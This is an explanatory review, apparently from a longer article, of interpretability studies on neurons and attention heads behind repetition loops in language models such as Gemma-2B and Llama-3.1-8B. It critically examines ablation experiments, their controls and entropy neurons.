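The shares of all neurons in a layer add up to 1. A negative share means the neuron works against the rest of the layer. By this measure, a neuron can be very active during loops and still contribute almost nothing to the layer's output.

When a phrase repeats back to back, its first copy comes immediately before the onset, so the "before" window always contains at least part of it. If the phrase is exactly 30 tokens long, the two windows contain the same words, first as new text and then as a repeat, so any effect of the wording cancels out.

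If the repeated phrase is four tokens long, the "before" window contains one copy of it and 26 other tokens, while the "after" window contains seven and a half copies. A neuron that responds to question marks would therefore score highly in a text stuck on "The driveway?", a loop that Gemma-2B produced. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes most effects of particular words, but not the effects of features that many loops share, such as short sentences with frequent full stops. Making each window as long as the phrase would remove the difference in the number of copies.

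Loops that begin gradually create the opposite problem. A neuron that responds to a repeated template, such as a series of sentences beginning "I have been using the same", may already be highly active before the onset. Its activation then rises little and it scores low, although it could help lead the model into the loop. The score therefore favours neurons that respond to exact copies over those that respond to near-copies.

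The "after" window is also, on average, 30 tokens later in the text than the "before" window. A neuron whose activation rises or falls with position in the text would therefore get a nonzero score even without a loop. This effect is probably small for most neurons over such a short distance. Hiraoka and Inui generated texts without loops for another experiment. Applying the same calculation to those texts, with windows at matching positions, would give a baseline to subtract.

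Even with these corrections, a high score would not show that a neuron causes loops, since the neuron may only respond to the repetition or even counteract it. Hiraoka and Inui therefore also zeroed the high-scoring neurons in new looping texts and strengthened them in texts that did not loop.

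## Switching the neurons off or up in small base models

Hiraoka and Inui ran both interventions on the same four base models, which had learned to continue text but had no further training as assistants.

### Zeroing the neurons from the onset

For each model, Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts with the same method as before. They then had the model regenerate each text from the onset of repetition, using greedy decoding with its top K repetition neurons set to zero at every step. As a control, they zeroed K randomly chosen neurons instead.

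Without an intervention, all 100 texts looped. Zeroing the repetition neurons stopped more loops than zeroing random neurons. The largest reduction across the four models and all values of K was 25 of the 100 texts.

In Gemma-2B, the researchers reached 35 percent by changing how they chose the neurons. They varied dataset size and window length one at a time, over the same ranges as in their analysis of layers. Zeroing more neurons generally stopped more loops, but this advantage shrank with long windows. Windows of 10 or 15 tokens worked best.

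Timing may explain why short windows did better. A neuron that activates only 25 tokens into the loop can still score well in a 30-token window, but by then the second copy is often complete. Zeroing a neuron that responds within ten tokens is more likely to stop the loop before it builds up.

The 35 percent figure is also the best result from 21 combinations, each tried with several values of K, so some of the improvement is probably luck. If the true rate were 30 percent, about 95 percent of 100-text samples would give results between 21 and 39 percent, a range that includes both 25 and 35.

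In their introduction, Hiraoka and Inui write that zeroing the neurons lowers the probability of repeated tokens, and Lazaridis and colleagues later describe the study in similar terms. But in the experiment, Hiraoka and Inui counted looping texts. This is a coarser measure, because a text can still loop even when the repeated token becomes much less probable.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes the same problem with attention heads in GPT-2. The model got 99.5 percent of a simple copying task right. When accuracy is that high, an ablation can make the model less confident without changing its top choice, and accuracy won't show the difference. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct word. Measuring the log probability of the repeated token would similarly show whether zeroing the neurons had weakened the loops that survived.

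### The driveway example

One of Gemma-2B's texts contains a question about what the reader loves most about their home, followed by possible answers written as two-word questions, such as "The location?", "The size?" and "The layout?" The 24th is "The driveway?", which the model then repeats until the end. Hiraoka and Inui zeroed the top 600 repetition neurons, about 0.2 percent of the model's total, from the second "The driveway?" on. The model stopped listing and wrote that the reader probably has "a million and one things" to love about their home. The new text is grammatical, but the next sentence reuses that phrase for the things people don't like.

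Hiraoka and Inui infer that some of the neurons make the model copy the template "The __?" while others make it copy the word "driveway". The example can't show whether different neurons do these two things, because the model wrote "If" instead of "The" and never had to fill the blank. A better test would be to zero smaller groups of neurons and look for texts in which the model keeps the template but fills in a new word, such as "The roof?".

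### Raising the activations

For the opposite experiment, Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new non-looping texts with each model. Each text consisted of ten random tokens followed by 200 tokens of greedy decoding. They then generated the texts again, adding 1.0 to the activation of each selected neuron at every step from the 51st token on, which left 160 tokens in which a loop could develop.

Loops became more common as K increased, and raising the activations of repetition neurons caused more loops than raising those of random neurons. But raising random neurons' activations also made many texts loop. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable hidden states, the vectors inside the model, also contribute to loops.

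The choice of texts probably contributes too. None of these texts loops beforehand, so a disturbance can only add loops, whereas in the zeroing experiment it can only remove them. Small base models also loop very readily under greedy decoding. Suppose an intervention only replaced each text with a fresh one, and 80 percent of fresh texts looped, about the rate that Mahaut and Franzon found in Pythia. Then 80 of the 100 texts without loops would start looping, and 20 of the 100 looping texts would stop, even if the neurons had nothing to do with repetition. Real interventions keep the earlier text, so this example is only an illustration, but it shows why the random control matters so much.

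The effect of adding 1.0 also depends on the model. In Pythia, which has plain MLP blocks, it adds the same vector at every token, while in the gated models the size and even the direction of the added vector change from token to token.

In Gemma-2B, raising the activations of repetition neurons caused more loops when the neurons had been chosen using larger datasets. Dataset size hardly affected how many repetition neurons each layer contained, but it must have affected which neurons were chosen, since raising the same neurons would have had the same effect.

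### Why the model finished its sentence first

Hiraoka and Inui noticed that loops did not begin as soon as they raised the neurons' activations. In their example, a Gemma-2B text about kitchen sinks, the second sentence calls a stainless steel drain "a great way to add a touch of class to your kitchen", and the third calls stainless steel sinks durable and easy to clean. The intervention begins near the start of the fourth sentence, which returns to the drain and repeats the phrase about a touch of class.

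With the neurons raised, the model finished the fourth sentence exactly as it had without the increase. It then copied the third sentence word for word, copied the fourth, and kept alternating between the two. In the original text, the fourth sentence was followed by "It is also very durable and easy to clean" and then a new question.

The third sentence comes from before the intervention changed the neurons' activations. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons make the model more likely to copy earlier text, not just to produce words that are easy to repeat.

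They don't explain the delay, but the wording of the text suggests a reason. From "is a great way" on, the fourth sentence repeats the second, so a push toward copying favoured words the model was about to write anyway. The first difference came after "kitchen.", where the model normally continued with "It" but copying produced "Stainless", the word that had followed "kitchen." the first time. An induction head would retrieve the same word.

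A small change to the logits is also more likely to change which word is most probable at the start of a sentence than in the middle of a phrase. In the middle of a phrase, the top word might have a probability of 0.90 and the second word 0.02. Adding 1 to the second word's logit makes it 2.7 times as probable relative to the top word, which is far too little to overtake it. At the start of a sentence, the two might have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and the same change puts the second word ahead.

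The original text was already close to looping, since its fourth and fifth sentences largely repeat its second and third. Turning up the neurons may only have pushed this existing repetition into a loop. Examples of loops caused by turning up random neurons would show whether those loops also copy text from before the intervention.

### What happened to ordinary text

On WikiText-2, Hiraoka and Inui found these changes in perplexity:

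| Model | Perplexity with repetition neurons zeroed | Perplexity with repetition neurons raised by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Moderate increase | Above 100 with 500 neurons |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Moderate increase | Above 100 with 800 neurons |
| Pythia-2.8B | Moderate increase | Large increase |
| LLM-jp-3-1.8B | Large increase, even with fewer neurons | Little change |

They consider the damage from zeroing acceptable, noting that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.34 on the same corpus. That comparison is weak because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Comparing the same model's perplexity before and after zeroing is more informative. Zeroing repetition neurons also did more damage than zeroing random neurons, so repetition neurons do help somewhat in predicting ordinary prose.

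When Hiraoka and Inui raised the activations of 0.17 percent of Gemma-2B's neurons, its perplexity rose above 100. LLaMA-3.2-3B passed the same level at 0.35 percent. They interpret the rise in perplexity as a sign that the model has become more likely to repeat itself. A model with a strong tendency to copy would predict Wikipedia articles badly, but so would a model that was broken in some other way. Loops that appear while perplexity is still close to normal are therefore better evidence that the neurons promote copying.

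### The opposite pattern in the Japanese model

The pattern was reversed in LLM-jp, where zeroing the repetition neurons did a lot of damage and raising their activations had very little effect. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that repetition neurons may be language-specific, so those found in repetitive Japanese text may have a different role in English text.

The experiment can't test this, because WikiText-2 is in English. Hiraoka and Inui had found the three English models' neurons using English text, but had found LLM-jp's using Japanese text. The difference could come from the model itself or from this mismatch. Testing LLM-jp on Japanese articles, or choosing its neurons from English loops, would help separate the two.

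Zeroing the neurons does damage in English text, so at least some of them are active and useful there. Saying that they are specific to Japanese doesn't explain this either, because such neurons should be mostly inactive in English, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing.

The size of the activations could account for both results. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that how much zeroing changes a component depends on the value it had before. If a neuron's activation is normally 5, zeroing changes it by 5 and adding 1.0 changes it by only 1. If its activation is normally 0.1, zeroing hardly changes it, while adding 1.0 makes it eleven times as large. LLM-jp's results would fit large activations, and the English models' results would fit small ones. A simple way to check this would be to compare the neurons' average activations on WikiText-2.

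### The larger Gemma model

Hiraoka and Inui repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, where the repetition neurons lie mainly in the last layer. Zeroing them prevented fewer loops than it did in Gemma-2B. This agrees with the translation study by Wang and colleagues, whose edit worked in the smaller Llama 2 model but not in the larger one. But raising the neurons' activations in Gemma-7B still had a large effect on repetition.

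Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the nature of repetition neurons depends on a model's size rather than its architecture. Two models from one family are weak evidence for this. Gemma-7B also has 688,128 neurons, 2.3 times as many as Gemma-2B, so the same K covers a smaller share of them.

Raising the neurons in Gemma-7B causes repetition, while zeroing them does little to reduce it. These results are compatible because neurons can cause loops without being necessary for most of the loops that arise on their own. Zeroing removes only what a neuron was contributing, whereas adding 1.0 can push its activation well beyond the usual range. If earlier layers already strongly favour the repeated token, it can stay ahead without the last layer's contribution. A large enough increase in the last layer can still make the model repeat a token when the other layers favour a different one.

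### The 30 percent estimate

Hiraoka and Inui infer from the reductions of 25 and 35 percent that these neurons are responsible for roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem, and they list the cause of the other 70 percent as an open question. The counts support only the narrower claim that the loop did not continue in up to 25 of 100 texts, or 35 with the best settings for Gemma-2B, once the neurons were off.

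Ablation results can't be read as shares of a problem that add up to 100 percent. If every loop needs both a group of attention heads that find the earlier copy and a group of neurons that promote the copied word, removing either group stops every loop, and each seems responsible for 100 percent of the problem. If either group is sufficient by itself, removing just one stops nothing, and each seems responsible for 0 percent.

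Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability methods based on interventions systematically miss such causes. The neurons may therefore have been promoting repetition in many of the loops that continued after they were switched off, because other components were strong enough to sustain those loops alone.

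Other components can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same effect with single attention heads and on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, and part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that erase some of what earlier components wrote.

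Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to damage. They oppose it in proportion to its strength, so they oppose it less when it weakens. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 units tested responded reliably in proportion to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it.

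If loops work the same way, zeroing the repetition neurons understates their direct contribution. Say they add 3 to the repeated token's logit, and neurons in later layers respond by subtracting 1.5. Zeroing the repetition neurons removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 1.5, half of their direct contribution. This net figure is enough for someone who just wants to stop loops.

General damage would make the estimate too high. Replacing a component's value deletes information, but it may also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that did the least harm. For the median component (an attention head or a whole MLP block), the best constant caused 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing did when GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right person's name.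 Some of the 25 loops may likewise have ended because zeroing gave later layers misleading information.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model, and Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zeroing principled unless a unit's default value is zero. Many MLP neurons nearly meet this condition because they are inactive at most tokens, so spoofing may be a smaller problem here than in Li and Janson's experiment, though it is still a concern for neurons that are active in ordinary text. Setting each neuron to its average from before the onset would remove the increase during the loop but keep the neuron's usual contribution. Hiraoka and Inui already computed these averages for their score.

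The random control should account for some of the general damage, but the 25 percent is the total reduction, before subtracting the effect of zeroing random neurons. If zeroing random neurons stopped 10 loops out of 100, only 15 of the 25 would be evidence for the selected neurons. Random neurons are also a poor match for the selected ones, because repetition neurons are most common in the last layer, and only about one in 18 neurons drawn at random from Gemma-2B is in that layer.

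Huang compared five selected attention heads with 1,000 random sets from the same layers. On held-out copying examples, ablating the selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the random sets. The selected heads mattered for copying, but Huang could not establish that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, because the evidence for a difference was weak in the main run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274).

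Some effects persist under stricter controls. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), ablating selected features, the units into which a separate network breaks down a model's activations, did more damage than ablating random features of similar activation size. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), ablating the selected neurons caused far more harm than ablating random neurons from the same layers and weight matrices.

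Zeroing repetition neurons raises perplexity on ordinary text more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, and this extra damage could partly explain why more loops stop. As another control, researchers could zero enough random neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount and then count the loops. Hiraoka and Inui zeroed neurons from all depths together, whereas Doan and colleagues later zeroed early, middle and late neurons separately.

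## How the effect of ablation depends on layer depth

Disabling induction heads harms in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Doan and colleagues hoped to stop loops without this harm by zeroing neurons at one depth at a time. They expected neurons to allow finer control because a model has far more neurons than heads. They presented the results in December 2025 at IJCNLP-AACL, a computational linguistics conference.

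### Three groups of neurons

Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, 458,752 neurons and 1,024 attention heads. They ranked the neurons by activation-difference score on 1,000 looping texts and grouped them by relative depth (the layer number divided by 32). The early group covers depths from 0 to 0.2 (up to layer 6), the middle group 0.4 to 0.6 (layers 13 to 19) and the late group 0.8 to 1.0 (layer 26 onward).

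This leaves out layers 7 to 12 and 20 to 25, or 12 of the 32. The experiment therefore can't show where between layers 19 and 26 the neurons begin to behave like late ones. Three of the five neurons that Wang and colleagues zeroed in Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers, were in layers 7, 8 and 10, which are among those left out.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui zeroed up to 250 of the highest-scoring neurons in each group. They stopped at 250 because that number had the largest impact on their classification tests. High-scoring neurons are most common in the deeper layers, so the top 250 early neurons probably have lower scores than the top 250 late ones and respond to loops much less. If ablating the early neurons has a weak effect, the cause could be their depth or their lower scores.

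### Effects on loops

Doan and colleagues repeated Hiraoka and Inui's zeroing experiment on 100 looping texts. Zeroing neurons in late layers cut repetition by up to 40 percent. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so this is not clearly larger than the 35 percent reduction that Hiraoka and Inui reached in Gemma-2B.

Zeroing the middle neurons also reduced loops ("substantially," according to the paper's conclusion), while zeroing the early neurons had a negligible effect. The text gives a percentage only for the late neurons, although the paper recommends zeroing the middle ones and the value of that advice depends on how many loops it stops.

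They also disabled attention heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Disabling the top 3 percent of induction heads, 31 in all, sharply reduced loops, but disabling more of them brought some of the loops back. Disabling random heads also reduced loops somewhat.

Doan and colleagues conclude from this both that various heads contribute to loops and that only a small subset is truly responsible, which are hard to reconcile. The return of the loops is weak evidence for the second conclusion, because disabling many induction heads led to broken output in their classification tests, and a damaged model can loop for unrelated reasons.

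### The cost in pattern classification

To measure how much ablation harmed in-context learning, the researchers gave the model five classification tasks. Each prompt contained labelled examples, usually ten, followed by a new item. The label "Foo" meant that an item followed the pattern and "Bar" meant that it did not, but the prompt never explained this. The items were strings of letters in three tasks and pairs of words in the other two. For the word pairs, the pattern was a fixed pair of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

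Recall is the share of items of one kind that the model labels correctly. The table shows how recall changed when the researchers zeroed 250 neurons, with ten examples in the prompt. The last column shows the change in overall accuracy for the late neurons. This is the average of the two changes in recall for those neurons, because half the items in each task followed the pattern.

| Task | With pattern | Without pattern | Early: recall with pattern | Middle: recall with pattern | Late: recall with pattern | Late: recall without pattern | Late: accuracy |
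|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | XHXH | ZEWF | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.43 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Recursion | VDDD | NOWT | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.56 | +0.25 | −0.16 |
| Centre-embedding | XBVBX | LQIFP | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.68 | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| Word pairs 1 | grape shark | onion cello | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.38 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Word pairs 2 | pumpkin scooter | peach pilot | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.59 | +0.21 | −0.19 |

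Zeroing late neurons lowered recall on patterned items by 0.38 to 0.68, while zeroing middle neurons lowered it by at most 0.07. This difference is the main evidence for the advice to zero middle neurons.

Zeroing the late neurons also raised recall on items without a pattern. Doan and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming less biased toward seeing repetition and so better at recognising its absence. But recall would also rise if the model answered "Bar" more often regardless of the item. Overall accuracy fell by 0.11 to 0.19, so the model did get worse at telling the two kinds of item apart, though by much less than one would infer from its recall on patterned items.

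The word-pair results are surprising because repetition neurons respond to repeated text, and nothing in "grape shark" repeats. The prompt's layout does repeat, with a label after every item. The late neurons may help the model use this layout to produce a label, rather than recognise the pattern in the item.

Disabling the top 31 induction heads did even more damage, lowering recall on patterned items by 0.53 to 0.77. Disabling 31 random heads lowered it by 0.05 at most. (One passage in the paper attributes the collapse to "three or more heads", but the numbers it gives match the table's results for 3 percent of heads.)

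Disabling only the top 1 percent of heads, about ten, lowered recall on items without a pattern by 0.19 to 0.47 and overall accuracy in the three letter tasks by 0.16 to 0.23, though it did not appear to hurt performance on patterned items. The model probably answered "Foo" too often with ten heads disabled and "Bar" too often with 31 disabled, so it is hard to interpret the change in either direction as a change in how well the model detects patterns.

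### Translation, sentiment and two other models

The researchers also tested two ordinary tasks. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. With five examples in the prompt, zeroing the late repetition neurons lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.857, while zeroing random neurons at the same depth gave 0.901 and zeroing the middle repetition neurons gave 0.896. Without examples, zeroing any group of repetition neurons changed F1 by at most 0.003.

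The second task was translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese, using data from the 2019 WMT conference. Here the researchers also report results for Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for Llama-2-13B. The changes in BLEU, in the order Czech, German, Chinese, were:

| Model | Examples in prompt | Middle neurons zeroed | Late neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | −0.8, +0.2, 0.0 | −12.0, −6.7, −5.8 |
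| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 | −4.0, −3.6, −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | +1.0, +0.4, +0.6 | +0.7, +2.9, +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | −0.5, +0.4, +0.4 | −0.5, −0.6, +0.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | +1.0, −0.5, +1.7 | +0.8, 0.0, +0.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 | 0.0, −0.2, −0.5 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing repetition neurons in late layers lowered scores by up to 12 points, while zeroing those in middle layers lowered them by less than one point. The larger drop can't come only from a weaker ability to learn from examples, because translation also got much worse when the prompt contained no examples. For Czech and German, the drop was larger with no examples than with five.

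Zeroing late neurons lowered the other two models' translation scores by less than one point, and without examples it raised Qwen's by up to 2.9 points. The strong contrast between middle and late neurons in translation therefore appears only in Llama-3.1-8B. In sentiment analysis, zeroing late neurons lowered the other two models' F1 by at most 0.015.

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Doan and colleagues write that zeroing the late neurons lowered BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to a human translation, in 17 of 18 tests across the three models, and that zeroing the middle neurons lowered it in 3 of 18. But their appendix tables show decreases in only 11 tests for the late neurons and in 6 for the middle neurons, and most of the decreases outside Llama-3.1-8B are tiny.

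They also write that zeroing middle neurons reduced repetition in the translations. The tables report Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are different from one another, which falls as repetition increases. Zeroing Llama-3.1-8B's middle neurons lowered Distinct-2 by 0.003 to 0.005, which does not suggest less repetition. In Qwen without examples, the score rose by 0.02 to 0.04, which is consistent with less repetition. Zeroing Llama-3.1-8B's late neurons lowered the score by as much as 0.07, so its translations may have become more repetitive, even though the same intervention had stopped loops in free-running text.

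### Do the heads switch the neurons on?

Zeroing late neurons and disabling induction heads had similar effects on patterned items, so Doan and colleagues tried both together. Disabling 250 late neurons and 31 heads reduced recall on patterned items by more than 0.90 in three of the five tasks, and by up to 0.96. Disabling random neurons and random heads together hardly changed recall. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, the joint ablation also did the most damage to patterned items.

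They conclude that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the repeated output. This is plausible because MLP neurons can receive information about earlier tokens only through attention, but the joint ablation is not good evidence for it.

At least some of the influence on the answer must bypass the path from the heads through these 250 neurons. In the repetition task, zeroing the neurons caused a drop of 0.43, while disabling the heads caused a drop of 0.77. Ablating both generally did more damage than ablating either alone. If the heads affected the answer only through these neurons, and the neurons responded only to the heads, either ablation would do the same damage and combining them would add nothing.

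Ablating both the heads and the neurons could produce much the same result even if the two groups were unconnected. If the intact model's recall is close to 1 and each ablation removes a fixed share of the remaining recall, zeroing the neurons in the repetition task leaves 0.57 of the recall. Disabling the heads leaves 0.23 of that, or 0.13, so the combined loss is 0.87. The same calculation gives losses of 0.90 for recursion and 0.92 for centre-embedding. All three are close to the reported losses.

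The results would also fit a partial chain, in which the heads affect the answer by other routes too. Researchers could test for a link by disabling the heads and then setting the neurons to their activations from the intact model. If recall recovers, the neurons carry the heads' signal. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their account of what the neurons do is based only on changes in performance after ablation, and they suggest tracing activations as a further check.

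The heads' part of the sequence is also uncertain. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". In ablations on 12 language models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Some of the heads that Doan, Hiraoka and Inui disabled may therefore have helped represent the task as well as match repeated tokens, which would help explain why disabling them also hurt the word-pair tasks.

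### Detectors in the middle, copiers at the end?

Hiraoka and Inui proposed that middle-layer neurons detect a repeating pattern and last-layer neurons copy it. Doan and colleagues treat this idea inconsistently. They write that the classification results run counter to it, because zeroing the supposed detectors hardly affected the model's ability to recognise patterns, but they conclude that their experiments reveal this same structure, with "intermediate-layer detectors and final-layer replicators".

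The results don't establish that the middle neurons detect patterns and the late neurons copy them. If the late neurons depended on the middle ones to detect patterns, zeroing the middle neurons should have done similar damage. Doan and colleagues suggest that later layers can compensate when the prompt is already full of repeated patterns. But 250 neurons are only about a quarter of a percent of those in the middle layers, so many others at the same depth could also be detecting patterns. The late neurons' effect on classification does not show that they copy, since choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" takes more than copying the latest label.

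The experiments do support a difference in use between middle and late neurons. Zeroing middle neurons reduced loops in Llama-3.1-8B with little effect on the classification tasks, whereas zeroing late neurons affected both.

### Spontaneous loops and patterns in a prompt

The researchers selected all these neurons using loops that the model entered by itself, so it was not obvious that any of them would matter for patterns in a prompt. Mahaut and Franzon found that Pythia-1.4B uses partly different attention heads in spontaneous loops and in loops prompted by repeated text, which is a reason for doubt.

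In spontaneous loops, the model gave its chosen tokens a high probability from the first few copies. In prompted loops, this probability started low and rose sharply around the second copy. Many attention heads contributed a little to the spontaneous loops, while a few contributed strongly to the prompted ones.

Mahaut and Franzon then tried to disturb the loops with top-p sampling. In one example, greedy decoding endlessly repeated the title of a film download. When the model started from ordinary text, it looped on a different film at p = 0.2 and did not loop at p = 0.6. When the prompt already contained the repeated title, the model kept repeating it even at p = 1, where sampling excludes no token. More generally, repeated text in the prompt made loops more stable, while spontaneous loops were more likely to change their wording or stop. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a model copies from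 nearby text when it lacks better information about what comes next.

If neurons are divided in the same way as heads, the middle neurons in Llama-3.1-8B may be mainly part of the mechanism behind spontaneous loops, and the late neurons may be part of both mechanisms. This would explain the pattern Doan and colleagues found. It would also help explain why disabling random heads reduced loops in their experiment. If many heads each support a spontaneous loop a little, a random selection will include some of them.

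A simpler explanation is that some late neurons respond to predictable text of any kind. After ten examples, a label almost certainly comes next, so these neurons could be active in both loops and classification without being part of a repetition mechanism.

The studies are also only partly comparable, because Mahaut and Franzon studied heads, not neurons, and their prompts called for word-for-word copying, while the classification tasks called for a label. They suggest that the two kinds of loop become more alike after several copies, as the repeated text takes up more of the context. The activation-difference score mostly misses that later stage. Spontaneous loops in Pythia-1.4B averaged about 25 tokens per cycle, so a 30-token window would typically cover little more than the second copy.

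The separation may also depend on model size. The smallest model tested, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads in both kinds of loop. Pythia-6.9B showed signs of the same separation as Pythia-1.4B, but the researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision and consider those results less reliable.

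## Neurons that respond to repetition without driving it

Some neurons become much more active when text repeats and yet work against the repetition. In GPT-2 Small, a last-layer neuron makes the model less certain of the next repeated token. In Llama-2-7B, a neuron near the input becomes active after hundreds of copies of one word, and the model then stops repeating it.

### How a neuron can change confidence without favouring a token

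The GPT-2 neuron is an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over the possible next tokens. With pᵢ for the probability of token i,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how certain last-layer neurons change this entropy while hardly changing which token is most probable.

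These neurons had looked puzzling because their output columns are unusually long, so they add a lot to the residual stream, but they have almost no direct effect on the logits. Training shrinks weights that don't help the model, which suggested that the long columns had some other use.

That use depends on a normalisation step between the last layer and the logits. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector x as follows:

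LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

Here mean(x) and var(x) are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, and ε is a tiny constant. A fixed adjustment of each entry follows. When a neuron adds a large vector, the divisor grows and everything else in x shrinks. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 entries, and the matrix that turns the result into logits maps about a dozen directions to almost nothing, so they have almost no effect on any of the 50,257 logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

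Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the repeated token has a logit of 4 while the other two have logits of 1 and 0. The repeated token's probability is 0.94 and the entropy is 0.27 nats. An entropy neuron then adds enough in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero to double the final layer norm's divisor. The logits halve to 2, 0.5 and 0, so the repeated token's probability drops to 0.74 and the entropy rises to 0.75 nats, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

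To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error, first letting the divisor change and then holding it at its original value. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect came from the divisor. In Pythia and Gemma-2B, the share was only 30 to 40 percent. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference.

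### A brake on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues then tested these neurons on repeated text. Each input was 100 tokens of web text followed by a copy of the same tokens, and they ran GPT-2 Small on 100 such inputs (500, according to the appendix). In the repeated half, the model's error and entropy both fell, as expected when it can copy earlier text. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons they tracked changed substantially. Among last-layer neurons, entropy neurons changed the most.

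The ablation clipped one neuron at a time, capping its activation in the second copy at its mean activation in the first copy. Unlike zeroing, this removes only the rise that comes with repetition.

Clipping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70 percent. Its activity had therefore been lowering the model's confidence while the text repeated. Clipping two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so neurons of the same type can have opposite effects.

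In 1,000 passages of web text that happened to contain a repeated six-token sequence, clipping neuron 2378 lowered entropy by up to 20 percent. The smaller effect makes sense because the neuron's activation builds up over a long repeat, and it builds up little in six tokens.

Lowering the model's confidence during repetition is useful because repeated text doesn't always continue as before. After "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." may be followed by a different name. Stolfo and colleagues describe neuron 2378 as a hedge that raises the loss slightly when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. Another entropy neuron, 2870, is strongly active only in the first few tokens of a long repeat, when the model has the least evidence that the copying will continue.

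They also tested whether induction heads drive these neurons, a link that Doan and colleagues later proposed for repetition neurons but didn't test directly. When they forced GPT-2's strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, neuron 2378's mean activation in the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. They then replaced the head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes most information about which token to copy, and the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating. This signal reaches the neuron indirectly, probably through attention and MLP blocks in later layers.

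This is good evidence that induction heads can activate MLP neurons during repetition. But the neuron they activate here suppresses repetition, so finding the same connection in another model would not show that its neurons enforce copying.

An activation-difference score would probably rank neuron 2378 highly, since its activation rises once the text repeats. The neuron is also in the last layer, where Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons. Their four models included Gemma-2B and a Pythia model, and both families have entropy neurons, though weaker ones. Some of the repetition neurons they found in the last layer may therefore be entropy neurons. Comparing the two sets in one model would show how many.

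Zeroing such a neuron would hardly change the number of loops under greedy decoding, because the model would nearly always pick the same tokens as before. Under sampling, zeroing it would make the model less likely to leave a loop.

Other last-layer neurons have the opposite effect when text repeats. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Stolfo and colleagues studied token frequency neurons, which move a prediction toward or away from how often each token occurs in general text. Four of the six they tracked became more active in the second copy of the text. Clipping three of those four raised the entropy, which shows that their increased activity had made the model more confident. Comparing activations alone would group these three neurons with neuron 2378.

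### Why a model stops repeating a word

A model asked to repeat a single word many times may start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to neurons that normally respond to the first token of a text.

The first token has a special role in attention. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Much of it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink takes up surplus attention while adding little to the head's output. In Llama-2-7B, it arises in three steps:

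1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads attend mainly to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. Its output therefore differs from that of later tokens.
2. In the next layer's MLP block, two "sink neurons" respond to this mark. They add a very large vector to the first token's residual stream.
3. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the token with this large vector.

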